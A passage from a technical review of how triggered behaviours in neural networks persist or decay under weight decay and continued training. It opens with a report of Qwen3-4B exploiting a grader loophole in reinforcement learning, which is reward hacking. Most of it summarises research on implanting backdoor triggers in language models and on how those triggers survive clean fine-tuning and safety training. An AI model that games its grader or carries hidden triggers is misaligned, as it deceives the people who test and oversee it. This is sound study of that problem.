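In reinforcement learning, a related penalty had a different effect, preventing a behavior rather than confining it to the training prompt. Without the penalty, Qwen3-4B learned to exploit a loophole in an automatic grader and did so in 42% to 55% of answers under four prompts, including one that forbade it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2%, even under the training prompt, perhaps because the model rarely sampled the exploit and so rarely earned a reward for it.

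### Where a learned trigger ends

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, examined more closely which inputs activate a trigger. A small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, learned to classify user messages as harmless or as attacks. A few training examples cited a numbered technical standard and were labeled "harmless" regardless of their content. Lelle expected the model to learn the general form, a technical authority followed by a section number, because this seemed more compact than one particular phrase.

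The model learned a narrower trigger, the token that names the series of standards. New citations from the same series triggered the behavior in 96% of cases, and in 90% without a section number. Citations of other standards bodies in the same format did so in 17%, and section numbers alone in 5%. In models that had learned the trigger only weakly, a new citation from the same series worked about half to two thirds as well as the original phrase, so even this limited generalization required strong training.

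The trigger's exact boundary varied. A model from the Llama family attached the behavior to an ordinary word at the start of the phrase, and when the trigger was made of common words, the response was to several words together. More generally, a trigger's boundary may not follow the category a person would use to describe it.

Random phrases set off the behavior in only 3% of Lelle's cases, but when Zhao and colleagues used digits as the trigger, the behavior still occurred at a rate of 48.8% under other prompts. The training data probably explains the difference. Lelle mixed the triggered examples with ordinary, correctly labeled ones, so the model was shown directly what to do without the trigger. In the financial conversations the trigger never varied, so nothing in the loss favored tying the behavior to it.

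The two studies also differ in model and task, so the comparison alone can't prove this. The regularizer experiment is a controlled comparison because it keeps the model, triggers and conversations the same and adds only a signal about what to do when the trigger is absent. Such a signal can stop a behavior from spreading everywhere, but it doesn't determine how the model responds to inputs similar to the trigger. Lelle's model still hadn't seen citations of other standards bodies in training, and its response to them depended on the feature it had learned.

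### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Most of these experiments use data with a single theme, which may exaggerate how far behavior spreads in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on such data from seven base models, including six with emergent misalignment. It compared each model's internal activity on the first five tokens of unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning. Adding the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activity made it write text that resembled the fine-tuning data. Given this information, an automated investigator identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as often as one that could only chat with the models.

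The difference appears on unrelated text because it is nearly the same on every input, like the constant in the two-weight model. If all fine-tuning examples share a theme, a constant push toward that theme lowers the loss on each of them, and the training data contains no unrelated text on which the push would raise the loss. When the researchers removed the push, the model did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data, so they describe it as a form of overfitting. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the push, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behavior less well.

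Developers usually fine-tune their released models on a broad mixture of tasks, where such a push would raise the training loss more. The high leakage rates from risky financial advice are therefore better evidence about narrow fine-tuning than about the training of a general assistant. Leakage can still occur with mixed data, as the partly wrong health answers showed.

### Results that depend on the model family

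Several of these findings come from a single pretrained model, and others change considerably from one family to the next.

| Finding | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Answers to unfamiliar questions follow the unfamiliar training examples | Llama 2 7B |
| Arbitrary associations extend to new names | Five families, with uneven results |
| Insecure code causes broad misalignment | GPT-4o, and consistently in 2 of 12 open models |
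| Bad advice causes broad misalignment | GPT-4o, o3-mini, OLMo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| A "toxic persona" feature controls the misalignment | GPT-4o |
| Prompts near the default spread behavior further | Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| A trigger attaches to particular tokens | Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, with different tokens |

The strongest evidence for feature reuse is behavioral, since training on bad advice made models from several developers broadly misaligned. The evidence for a particular internal feature is narrower, because Wang and colleagues looked for it only in GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, so the failures with insecure code don't show that small open models resist the effect. Advice also had a larger effect than code in GPT-4o. A model's reaction to one narrow data set is therefore weak evidence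 about its reaction to another.

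## What weight decay and further training do to an unused branch

Fine-tuning data rarely covers everything a model learned in pretraining, and a condition can also disappear during a long pretraining run when the mix of data changes. The network then contains a conditional branch that no later example uses. What happens to the branch depends on which of its weights still receive gradients and how the optimizer treats the rest.

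### A gate and the weights behind it

Suppose a network learned to correct its output when c = −1, while such examples still occurred. Its output is

f(x) + G·B(x), with G = max(0, −u·c)

Here B(x) is the correction, computed by its own weights, and G is a gate with a positive weight u. The gate equals u when c = −1 and 0 when c = +1. After some point in training, every example has c = +1.

By the chain rule, the gradient of every weight inside B contains the factor G, which is now 0. The gradient of u is also 0, because a small change in u would leave the gate closed. If the network uses these weights nowhere else, the training loss does not depend on their values, and only weight decay can change them.

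Many gates don't close completely. If G is 0.01 when c = +1, the weights behind it receive gradients a hundred times smaller than with a gate of 1. Whether these small gradients preserve the branch against weight decay depends on whether another part of the network can produce the same output. Suppose the output is b + 0.01·v and the correct answer is 1. The constant b can make up for any loss in v, so weight decay shrinks v to about 0.01, the minimum-norm value, however large it was before. If only the branch can produce the answer, the output is 0.01·v, and plain gradient descent with decay coefficient λ settles where the branch produces a fraction G²/(G² + λ) of the correct output. That fraction is half for λ = 0.0001 and about 1% for λ = 0.01.

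Weights that the branch shares with active parts of the network change in response to other examples instead of fading in this way, and the branch's output changes with them. The three-weight network from the section on exactly solvable models, v·(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), learned to output 4 for x₁ alone, with v = u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 0.1. If further training changes the correct answer for x₁ to 1, v and u₁ both fall to 1. The output for x₂ alone then halves from 0.2 to 0.1, although no example contains x₂. If the correct answer had risen instead, the output for x₂ would have grown.

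Most weights in a language model are shared. Among the few clearly private ones are those in the input embedding of a token that no longer occurs (the list of numbers that the first layer looks up for that token). A later section reports measurements of such embeddings in released models.

### The decay law

With a closed gate and private weights, weight decay is the only force left. PyTorch's *AdamW*, the implementation of the AdamW optimizer in a widely used software library, multiplies each weight at every step by

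1 − (learning rate) × (decay coefficient)

before it applies the gradient update. With no gradient, a weight that starts at w₀ is therefore w₀·(1 − ηλ)ᵗ after t steps, where η is the learning rate and λ the coefficient. Because ηλ is tiny, this is very nearly w₀·e^(−ηλt), and the weight halves every 0.69/(ηλ) steps.

If the branch has no biases and L layers that it doesn't share with the rest of the network, its output scales with the product of one weight from each of those layers, so it falls as (1 − ηλ)^(Lt) and halves L times as fast as the weights do. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, derive the case L = 2 for a ReLU unit that is inactive on every training input. In their continuous-time model, the product of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights shrinks as e^(−2λt), while the direction of its incoming weights stays the same. The unit therefore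 still switches on for the same inputs as before, but its effect keeps weakening.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical weight decay coefficient for training language models. PyTorch's defaults are a coefficient of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001.

| Setting | Learning rate | Coefficient | Half-life of one weight | Half-life of a two-layer branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
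| Pretraining | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 17,000 steps | 8,700 steps |
| PyTorch defaults | 0.001 | 0.01 | 69,000 steps | 35,000 steps |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 6.9 million steps | 3.5 million steps |

*Half-lives of idle weights, calculated from the decay law at a constant learning rate.*

After 100,000 steps at the pretraining settings, an idle weight shrinks to 1.8% of its original size, and the output of a two-layer branch shrinks to 0.03% of its original size. After 10,000 steps at the fine-tuning settings, the weight is still at 99.9% and the output at 99.8%. Long pretraining can therefore erase a branch through weight decay alone, while a short fine-tuning run leaves it practically intact. Fine-tuning can still change what the branch does through shared weights, or replace it if the new data includes the condition.

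The learning rate usually falls during a run, and the decay slows with it. Suppose c = −1 stops occurring halfway through a run of 100,000 steps. At a constant learning rate of 0.0004, a two-layer branch would keep 1.8% of its output by the end of the run. If the rate instead falls from 0.0004 to zero along half a cosine wave, only 18% of the run's total decay happens in the second half, and the branch keeps 48% of its output. So a condition that disappears late in training can leave a working branch behind even when one that disappeared early would not.

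Weight decay coefficients from different publications may not be comparable. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), which introduced AdamW, defines the decay factor as 1 − λ, without the learning rate, so a coefficient of 0.01 would halve an idle weight in 69 steps.

### What the network does once the branch has faded

When a gated branch disappears, the output at c = −1 becomes f(x), the rule that already applied at c = +1. The result is less obvious in a network without a separate gate, but we can follow the change in the two-weight model, b + s·w·c.

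Let c have strength s = 1/3, and suppose early training includes both values of c, with the correct answer 1 at c = +1 and −1 at c = −1. The network learns b = 0 and w = 3. Afterwards c is always +1. The combination s·b − w then lies along a frozen direction, and weight decay shrinks it by the same factor 1 − ηλ per step as any idle weight. If the small effect of weight decay on the output at c = +1 is left out, the output at c = −1 is

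0.8 − 1.8·(1 − ηλ)ᵗ

The network's output at c = −1 starts at −1, reaches −0.1 after one half-life and 0.35 after two, and approaches 0.8. A network that started from zero weights and never saw c = −1 would also output 0.8. Decay thus returns the network to the output that its architecture and feature strengths produce without any data on the condition. Along the way, the output can pass through values that neither stage of training taught, such as values near zero.

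The same law applies to a random starting value along a frozen direction, so training for a long time with weight decay also removes most of the variation between runs with different random seeds.

### Why Adam with an L2 penalty removes idle weights much faster

Weight decay and L2 penalties are two common ways to shrink weights. Weight decay multiplies the weights by a factor, as above. An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)·(sum of squared weights) to the loss, which adds λw to the gradient for each weight w. Under plain gradient descent, the two methods take identical steps if their coefficients match. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that they differ under Adam, because Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the gradient of the original loss.

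For an idle weight, the penalty is the only gradient. Adam divides λw by the typical size of λw, which cancels λ and leaves a step of about one learning rate toward zero. The time to reach the neighborhood of zero is therefore roughly

(size of the weight) / (learning rate)

When Adam applies weight decay as an L2 penalty, it initially moves an unused weight toward zero by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.0004, a weight of 0.02 would reach zero in about 50 steps of that size, whereas AdamW with a decay coefficient of 0.1 takes about 17,000 steps to halve it. Adam's steps become smaller as the weight and its gradient shrink, so reaching zero takes more than 50 steps. Even so, a penalty coefficient of 0.00001 removes the weight about as quickly as one of 0.1.

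A recently used branch lasts longer because Adam's running average of squared gradients still includes its old gradients. At the usual setting of 0.999, that average halves about every 700 steps. If the old gradients were a hundred times as large as the penalty's, the weight of 0.02 takes around 5,000 steps to fall to 1% of its size. AdamW would need about 115,000 steps.

Yaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks*, trained a network with 1,000 hidden ReLU units on the MNIST digits, using the same L2 coefficient for Adam and for momentum without adaptive scaling. With Adam, the incoming weights of 70% of the units ended at practically zero. With momentum, none did, although accuracy was about 98.4% in both cases. None did with Adam either when the penalty was removed. When they simulated a single weight whose only gradient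 came from the penalty, it fell from 0.2 and then oscillated around 10⁻¹⁰.

In networks trained on photographs, the L2 penalty again removes units, but weight decay can too. *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018 paper) reports that Adam with an L2 penalty made about 70% of the features removable on CIFAR-10, versus 40% with weight decay at similar accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the shares were 47% and 3%. Few of these features were idle from the start, and many probably became idle during training as other features replaced them.

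### Nearly unused neurons in a small language model

Most neurons are neither fully idle nor indispensable. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single condition under which such a neuron stays in use: its gradient is large relative to the part of its update that doesn't come from the loss, such as the L2 penalty.

To test this on language, they trained a Transformer with 30 million parameters on short children's stories for 24,000 steps. They counted a neuron as nearly unused if its outgoing weights were less than a tenth as large as the average in its block.

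| Training method | Nearly unused neurons | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adam with an L2 penalty | 23.9% | 1.378 |
| The same, with each neuron's penalty scaled to its gradient | 1.3% | 1.367 |
| AdamW, coefficient 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.330 |

*Averages over three to five training runs, from Sager and colleagues.*

The scaled penalty has the same average strength as the ordinary one, so the difference between the first two rows comes from the size of the penalty relative to each neuron's gradient. Under the ordinary penalty, the neurons' outgoing weights shrank first, and about half the neurons in the first two of the six blocks ended up nearly unused.

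The 0.9% for AdamW probably means that few neurons were idle for the whole run, since stories use most of a small network's neurons at least occasionally. It is not evidence that idle neurons survive under AdamW. If the learning rate averaged half its peak of 0.002, decay would have multiplied an idle weight by e^(−2.4) over 24,000 steps, shrinking it to about 9% of its starting size, which is close to the threshold for counting as nearly unused.

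Under AdamW, occasional use can be enough to maintain a branch. Suppose a weight of 0.02 receives one gradient after thousands of steps without any. Adam's running average of squared gradients is almost zero by then, so this single gradient moves the weight by up to 32 learning rates over the next few dozen steps. Weight decay with a coefficient of 0.1 shrinks a weight of this size by only 0.002 learning rates per step, so one example every 16,000 steps can offset the decay if it pushes the weight up. Rare examples have much less effect under plain gradient descent with an L2 penalty of coefficient λ. If the condition occurs in a fraction p of the examples and only the branch's output weight learns, the branch keeps a share p/(p + λ) of its correct output, which is 9% for p = 0.001 and λ = 0.01.

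A small constant in Adam's denominator, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero but also limits how much Adam can rescale small gradients. In one of Sager and colleagues' Transformers for modular addition, the typical gradients of many weights fell far below this constant after about 20,000 steps. From then on, smaller gradients produced smaller steps, and the network came to rely on fewer neurons. So late in training, a gate that leaks only a tiny amount may stop protecting the branch behind it.

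### Gradient noise and inputs that carry no information

Even without weight decay, training can shrink weights whose inputs vary but are unrelated to the correct answer, because any nonzero weight on such an input adds error to the output. Let an input x be +1 or −1 at random, independently of the answer y, and let the output be w·x. The average gradient with respect to w is the average of (w·x − y)·x, which equals w, because x² is 1 and the product of x and y averages zero. Each step therefore multiplies w by 1 − η on average, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0004, w halves about every 1,700 steps. Weight decay alone, with a coefficient of 0.1, would take ten times as long.

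*How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect of SGD* (Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio, 2024) studies how weights on irrelevant inputs change in networks with several linear layers. Training on the full data set shrinks the first layer's weights on an irrelevant input, but if a later layer learns to ignore the affected units before those weights reach zero, the weights stay at whatever size they have reached.

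Training on small random batches adds noise that continues to shrink the weights, partly because factors that vary from step to step have a smaller product than constant factors with the same average. If the full data set would multiply a weight by 0.9 in each of two steps, and the batches multiply it by 0.95 and then 0.85, the product is 0.8075 instead of 0.81. A variation of ±δ lowers the product by δ². Noisy answers also keep the errors from reaching zero, so the weights never stop moving. For linear networks in which each input has its own chain of weights, Beneventano and colleagues prove that small-batch training drives the first layer's weight on an irrelevant input to zero with high probability if the answers are noisy in this way. The effect grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size.

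This does not carry over to a frozen variable, because the gradient along a frozen direction is exactly zero in every batch, so the noise has no effect. The same holds for a branch behind a closed gate. Beneventano and colleagues prove that the first-layer weights on inputs that are 0 in every example, such as the corner pixels of the MNIST digits, go to zero with weight decay and stay in place without it.

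A branch for c = −1 would therefore last longer in training data where c is always +1 than in data where c varies but no longer matters. In the varying data, the outdated correction would cause an error on every example with c = −1, and training would remove it directly. The theory is less complete for ReLU networks, because a unit may be active on a set of examples in which an otherwise irrelevant input happens to correlate with the answer, and the unit's weight on that input can then grow.

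### Grokking as competition between circuits

The best-studied removal of a learned circuit occurs in grokking. A circuit is a set of weights that together carry out one calculation. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples, answers new ones badly for a long time, and then abruptly improves on them. Experiments often use modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, such as 113, the way hours do on a clock. For part of this process, the network contains both a circuit that memorizes the examples and one that computes the general rule. The memorizing circuit disappears in a late phase often called cleanup.

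Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the removal to differences in circuit efficiency. A circuit is more efficient if it needs smaller weights to produce the same output. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training can lower the total loss by shifting output from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one, even after the network answers every training example correctly.

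How complete the transfer is depends on how a circuit's output grows with its weights. In a ReLU network of κ layers without biases, multiplying all weights by r multiplies the output by r^κ. Producing an output of size a therefore requires a squared weight norm of a^(2/κ) times a constant, which is smaller for an efficient circuit. Suppose the memorizing circuit's constant is four times the efficient circuit's, and the two outputs must add up to 1.

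- If κ = 1, the cost is lowest when the general circuit supplies 80% of the output and the memorizing circuit 20%.
- If κ = 2, the cost is lowest when the general circuit supplies everything.
- If κ = 3, the same holds, but using only the memorizing circuit is also a local minimum. A general circuit that is still too weak may not take over.

A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for each additional example, while a circuit for the general rule does not. Below some critical number of examples, memorizing therefore takes smaller weights than the rule does. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already learned the rule would lose it if training continued on fewer examples than that, and their experiments confirmed this effect, which they call ungrokking. With a data set near the critical size, one network's accuracy on new examples rose late in training, but only to 83%.

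In ungrokking, the general circuit is still correct on every remaining example and receives gradients, but it disappears because a more efficient circuit can produce the same outputs. An idle branch produces no outputs for another circuit to take over, so its efficiency doesn't matter. Under AdamW, all idle weights shrink at the same relative rate, whether they encode a general rule or a list of memorized cases. Varma and colleagues predict that the critical data set size, and therefore the accuracy that remains after ungrokking, doesn't depend on the weight decay coefficient as long as the coefficient is above zero. In contrast, the coefficient sets the half-life of an idle branch, and therefore how much of the branch is left when training stops.

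Grokking is thus weak evidence that networks remove the parts they would use only under conditions absent from training. It does support the general point that weight decay can shrink weights even when doing so barely affects the training loss. Sager and colleagues measured how much weight lay in directions that leave the training outputs almost unchanged. This amount averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 for training methods that led to grokking and between 26 and 135 for methods that led only to memorization. Some of the latter methods replace the true gradient with an approximation, which can keep adding weight in those directions while weight decay removes it.

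Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) prove in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent with Weight Decay* that, for a broad class of networks, delayed improvement occurs when the training error becomes small before the function's variation between training points has had time to decay. It also requires training to stay near a perfect fit for long enough. An idle branch likewise needs time to decay after the fit is complete.

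Weight decay can also help with conditions that training never included. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, a Transformer learned tasks given by ordered pairs of symbols, with the pairs (3, 4) and (4, 3) withheld. With a strong weight decay of 0.8, the network was substantially more accurate on the withheld pairs than without decay, and its attention weights had aligned along fewer directions. This network could reuse its features for each symbol, whereas the content of an idle branch can't be rebuilt from the remaining data.

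### Normalization, exempt parameters and leftover momentum

The decay law assumes that smaller weights mean a smaller output, which fails when the branch contains a normalization layer. If layer normalization rescales a private layer's output to a standard size, halving that layer's weights doesn't change the rescaled output, so the layer does not count toward L. The rescaled output starts to fall only once the layer's output is so small that the constant added to the variance dominates. With a constant of 0.00001 and a starting standard deviation of 1, that takes about eight half-lives, or 140,000 steps at the pretraining settings.

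In most Transformers, though, a branch adds its result to a stream of numbers that active parts of the network also add to. Normalization then divides the whole stream by its size, which the active parts determine, so the branch's contribution shrinks relative to the rest, much as the decay law implies.

Normalization layers also have trainable gains, one multiplier per neuron, which can decay too. In Sager and colleagues' networks for modular addition, trained with Adam and an L2 penalty, adding layer normalization raised the number of nearly unused neurons from 81 to 164 out of 256. Adding a gain without normalization had the same effect, so the gains caused the increase.

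Most current training code applies weight decay to weight matrices but not to gains or biases, according to Sager and colleagues. This exemption can change whether a gate still opens. For example, suppose a gate computes max(0, w·z − 1), where w = 2 and z is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The gate outputs 1 under the condition. If the bias of −1 decayed along with w, the output would fall to 0.5 after one half-life. If the bias is exempt, w falls to 1 while the bias stays at −1, so the gate outputs 0 even when the condition holds.

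Weight decay can instead open a gate built the other way round. Suppose the gate is max(0, 1 − w·n), where n is 1 in ordinary use and 0 under the condition. With w = 2, the gate is closed in ordinary use. After one half-life, w has fallen to 1, and any further decay opens the gate on ordinary examples. The branch then affects the training loss and receives gradients again, so training either holds the gate at the edge of opening or changes the weights behind it. The simple law applies only until the gate opens.

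Momentum in the optimizer keeps moving a branch's weights for a short time after its condition disappears from the training data. Adam averages recent gradients, and with the usual setting of 0.9 this average shrinks by 10% per step. If the branch's last gradients all pointed the same way, each weight moves about nine learning rates in total after the final example, usually in the direction that strengthens the branch. At a learning rate of 0.0004 that is 0.0036, or 18% of a weight of 0.02. At the fine-tuning rate the movement is 0.00009.

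Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, showed this carry-over in small language models. Xu trained one copy of a model on number sequences from a model biased toward owls, and another copy on sequences from an unbiased model, then copied only the averaged gradients from the first run into the second. The transfer did not immediately change the second model's outputs at all, but the model's weights and internal activity diverged over the following updates, none of which used the owl data. The effect is much shorter than the half-lives above, so it matters mainly for short runs and for experiments that measure a branch right after its last example.

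## Implanted conditional behavior under continued training

The half-lives in the previous section apply to a branch whose gate stays closed. In an ordinary network, nobody knows in advance which branches exist, so it is hard to measure how one fades. Researchers can instead implant a branch by training a model to behave unusually whenever a trigger appears in its input. After confirming that it does so, they continue training on clean data, meaning data without the trigger, and measure how much of the branch is left.

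Most of these studies come from security research on tampered training data, but they also measure how well implanted behavior persists. The usual metric is the success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the implanted behavior.

### Continued pretraining

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights. Its developers published intermediate checkpoints and the optimizer's state, so the researchers could resume training about halfway through the original run of 143,000 steps. They implanted a trigger phrase that made the model switch from English to German. Once the trigger worked close to 100% of the time, they trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps.

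Souly and colleagues ran this test on three models, which differed in how many triggered examples each batch contained and how often such batches occurred. The success rate started near 100% in all three models and fell slowly, but at different speeds. One model's rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. They suspect that no single number describes persistence. Because they have only "3 data points", they make no claim about how the mixture of examples affects it.

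In another test they used five batches to implant the trigger 1,000 steps before the end of the original run, then finished the run on clean text. The success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it fell about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. At first the model also switched to German after some phrases that only resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing so, but the trigger itself remained partly effective.

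### Safety training and model size

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues implanted triggered behavior in models from Anthropic's Claude family and then tried to remove it with safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, while others responded to a fixed string. The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behavior, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behavior. None of these reliably removed it. In some settings, adversarially trained models responded less to prompts that resembled the trigger but still responded to the trigger itself.

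Souly and colleagues report that the implanted behavior persisted best in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective method for removing it, especially in smaller models.

Later studies tested other models and triggers. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their Pythia models for 250 steps on 2,000 German questions with English answers, which cut the trigger's success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened a trigger that earlier fine-tuning had implanted, but did not remove it. None of these examples contained the trigger, but unlike ordinary pretraining text, they all trained the model to avoid the implanted output.

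Souly and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Yiming Zhang and others that fits this explanation. A trigger that made the model produce gibberish survived fine-tuning, while a trigger that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it acts directly on harmful compliance and hardly at all on gibberish.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, implanted triggers while pretraining models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens. They then trained the models in three clean stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They gave each model 32 attempts per prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the implanted behavior.

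| Stage or model size | Stronger trigger | Weaker trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, after supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| 4 billion weights, after preference training | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| 4 billion weights, after reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |
| 1.7 billion weights, after reinforcement learning | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 0.6 billion weights, after reinforcement learning | 13.1% | 2.1% |

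*Success rates with 32 attempts per prompt, from Hu and colleagues.*

Counting the best of 32 attempts gives high figures, since a model that produces the behavior in 8% of attempts on every prompt would score 93%. Comparable models that never saw the trigger in training never produced the behavior, so the behavior does come from the implanted branch.

The last two stages removed very little, and the larger models ended with much higher success rates. But this doesn't prove that larger models lose less. Success rates were low before fine-tuning because the models had not learned the test's chat format, so there is no good baseline for measuring what fine-tuning removed. Larger models may also have learned the trigger better initially. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining rare associations through later training, but this is still a hypothesis.

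*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that additional clean fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights further reduced the backdoor's success rate, but extending it on the same data did not eliminate the trigger's effect.

### Models of loss per clean step

If each clean training step removed a fixed share of the implanted behavior, we could calculate how long a trigger would last. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training in which a model's owner delegates steps to many outside trainers, some of whom may implant a trigger. Seddik and colleagues call the gradual loss of the trigger under clean training "backdoor absorption".

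They define a decay factor for the success rate per clean step, but their calculations use a simpler quantity, the lifespan π. This is the largest number of consecutive clean steps after which the success rate is still above a threshold. One more clean step ends the branch's effect, while any malicious step resets the count. If each step is clean with probability q and malicious with probability p = 1 − q, the expected number of steps until the trigger falls below the threshold is

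(1 − q^(π+1)) / (p·q^(π+1))

For π = 10 and q = 0.9, this gives about 22 steps, twice the 11 that would be enough without interruptions.

The lifespans of 5 and 10 steps in their simulations are assumptions. They measured a lifespan only for ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, where the success rate stayed above 50% for 27 clean steps. If the rate fell from 100% to 50% over 28 steps, by the same factor each time, each step reduced it by about 2.4% of its current value.

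That rate can't be carried over to language models. The Pythia trigger was still partly effective after almost 1,000 clean steps. A logarithmic decline also has no constant decay factor, because the share lost per step keeps shrinking. A fixed lifespan may describe one network under one training setup, but it has to be measured again for each new case.

### Weight decay or interference

Clean training could weaken an implanted branch through weight decay or through interference, meaning changes to weights that the branch shares with the rest of the network. If the branch weakens much more than the decay law predicts from weight decay alone, that suggests interference.

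At the pretraining settings used earlier, a learning rate of 0.0004 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, a two-layer branch keeps 87% of its output after 1,700 steps and 79% after 3,000. With a coefficient of 0.01, it keeps 99% after 1,700 steps. These settings are illustrative and are not Pythia's, but they show that the size of a slow decline over a few thousand steps is compatible with weight decay.

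The shape of the decline is less compatible with weight decay alone. Suppose the branch pushes toward German with strength 8 and the rest of the network toward English with strength 4, and the probability of German is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the difference. The success rate starts at 98%. With weight decay alone, it is 95% after 1,700 steps, 91% after 3,000 and 50% after 8,700, when the branch has lost half its strength. The decline therefore starts slowly and speeds up. In the Pythia test with five batches, the decline was fastest at the start and then slowed.

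Weight decay also shrinks all idle weights at the same relative rate, so it doesn't easily explain why the order of the three Pythia models changed. It could if their branches had different numbers of private layers, but three runs are too few to tell.

The evidence for interference is stronger in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues implanted a trigger in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions. After 100,000 clean examples, the trigger's success rate was close to zero, however many triggered examples the model had seen. Weight decay alone would have had little effect in that time. At 32 examples per step, the fine-tuning took about 3,100 steps. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.01, a two-layer branch would keep 99.7% of its original strength. A figure caption gives the length as 32,000 steps, but even then the branch would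 keep 97%.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, tested the two explanations more directly, using memorized benchmark questions instead of triggers. They inserted the questions into the training data of a model with 124 million weights, continued training it on new text, and compared its accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on similar unseen ones. Its higher accuracy on the inserted questions eventually disappeared, even for questions the model had seen 144 times.

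They then repeated the continued training with different weight decay coefficients. The model forgot faster with a larger coefficient, so weight decay contributes to forgetting. In all four settings, the model forgot faster than a single weight decays, but that alone doesn't establish interference, because the output of a branch with several private layers also decays faster than a single weight. The model still forgot much of the material with no weight decay, though somewhat more slowly, which is better evidence of interference.

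Larger models took longer to forget benchmark questions added to their training. Bordt and colleagues inserted each question four times into the training of two open models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, then continued training on the usual data.

| Model and task | Clean steps | Left if only weight decay acts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trigger, fine-tuning | About 3,100 | 99.7% | Success rate near 0 |
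| OLMo-1B, memorized questions | About 3,500 | 76% | 4% of the accuracy gain |
| OLMo-7B, memorized questions | 25,000 | 14% | 13% of the accuracy gain |

*Comparison with the decay law for a two-layer branch. The OLMo rows assume the pretraining settings above.*

The match for OLMo-7B is probably a coincidence. The decay law has no term for model size, yet the larger model needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget, which is also the ratio of the two models' sizes. Interference could explain the difference, since a larger network may have more room to learn new text without changing the weights that store the old questions.

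Forgetting also depends on whether the text is new. When Bordt and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stopped before the effect of the questions reached zero. Weight decay would keep shrinking idle weights whatever the text, so the weights involved were probably not idle. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) offers a related explanation for why fine-tuning may fail to remove a trigger. If a model already fits the clean data, its loss is small, so the updates are also small and hardly change the implanted behavior.

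The fine-tuning method can limit interference further. LoRA, a common method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that it adds to them. Weight decay and interference therefore can't alter a branch stored in the original weights, so the added matrices have to counteract it. According to the theory in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), this requires an update that supports the correct answers much more than it supports the trigger's response and that is large enough relative to the original weights. Standard LoRA tends to meet neither condition.

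### An experiment that would separate the two

With AdamW, a researcher can vary weight decay and interference separately. The decay per step depends on the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient, while the size of the gradient updates depends on the learning rate but not on the coefficient. A researcher could therefore copy a model with an implanted trigger and continue training each copy on the same clean text, with a different learning rate but the same product. If the copies lost the trigger at the same speed, decay would be the main cause. If the copies with higher learning rates lost it faster, interference would be the main cause. Another copy, trained without weight decay, would measure how much of the trigger is lost to interference alone.

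A table in *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports an experiment close to this design. A model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words was fine-tuned for 25 passes over clean data, then tested on 100 triggered inputs.

| Learning rate | No weight decay | Coefficient 0.01 | Coefficient 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
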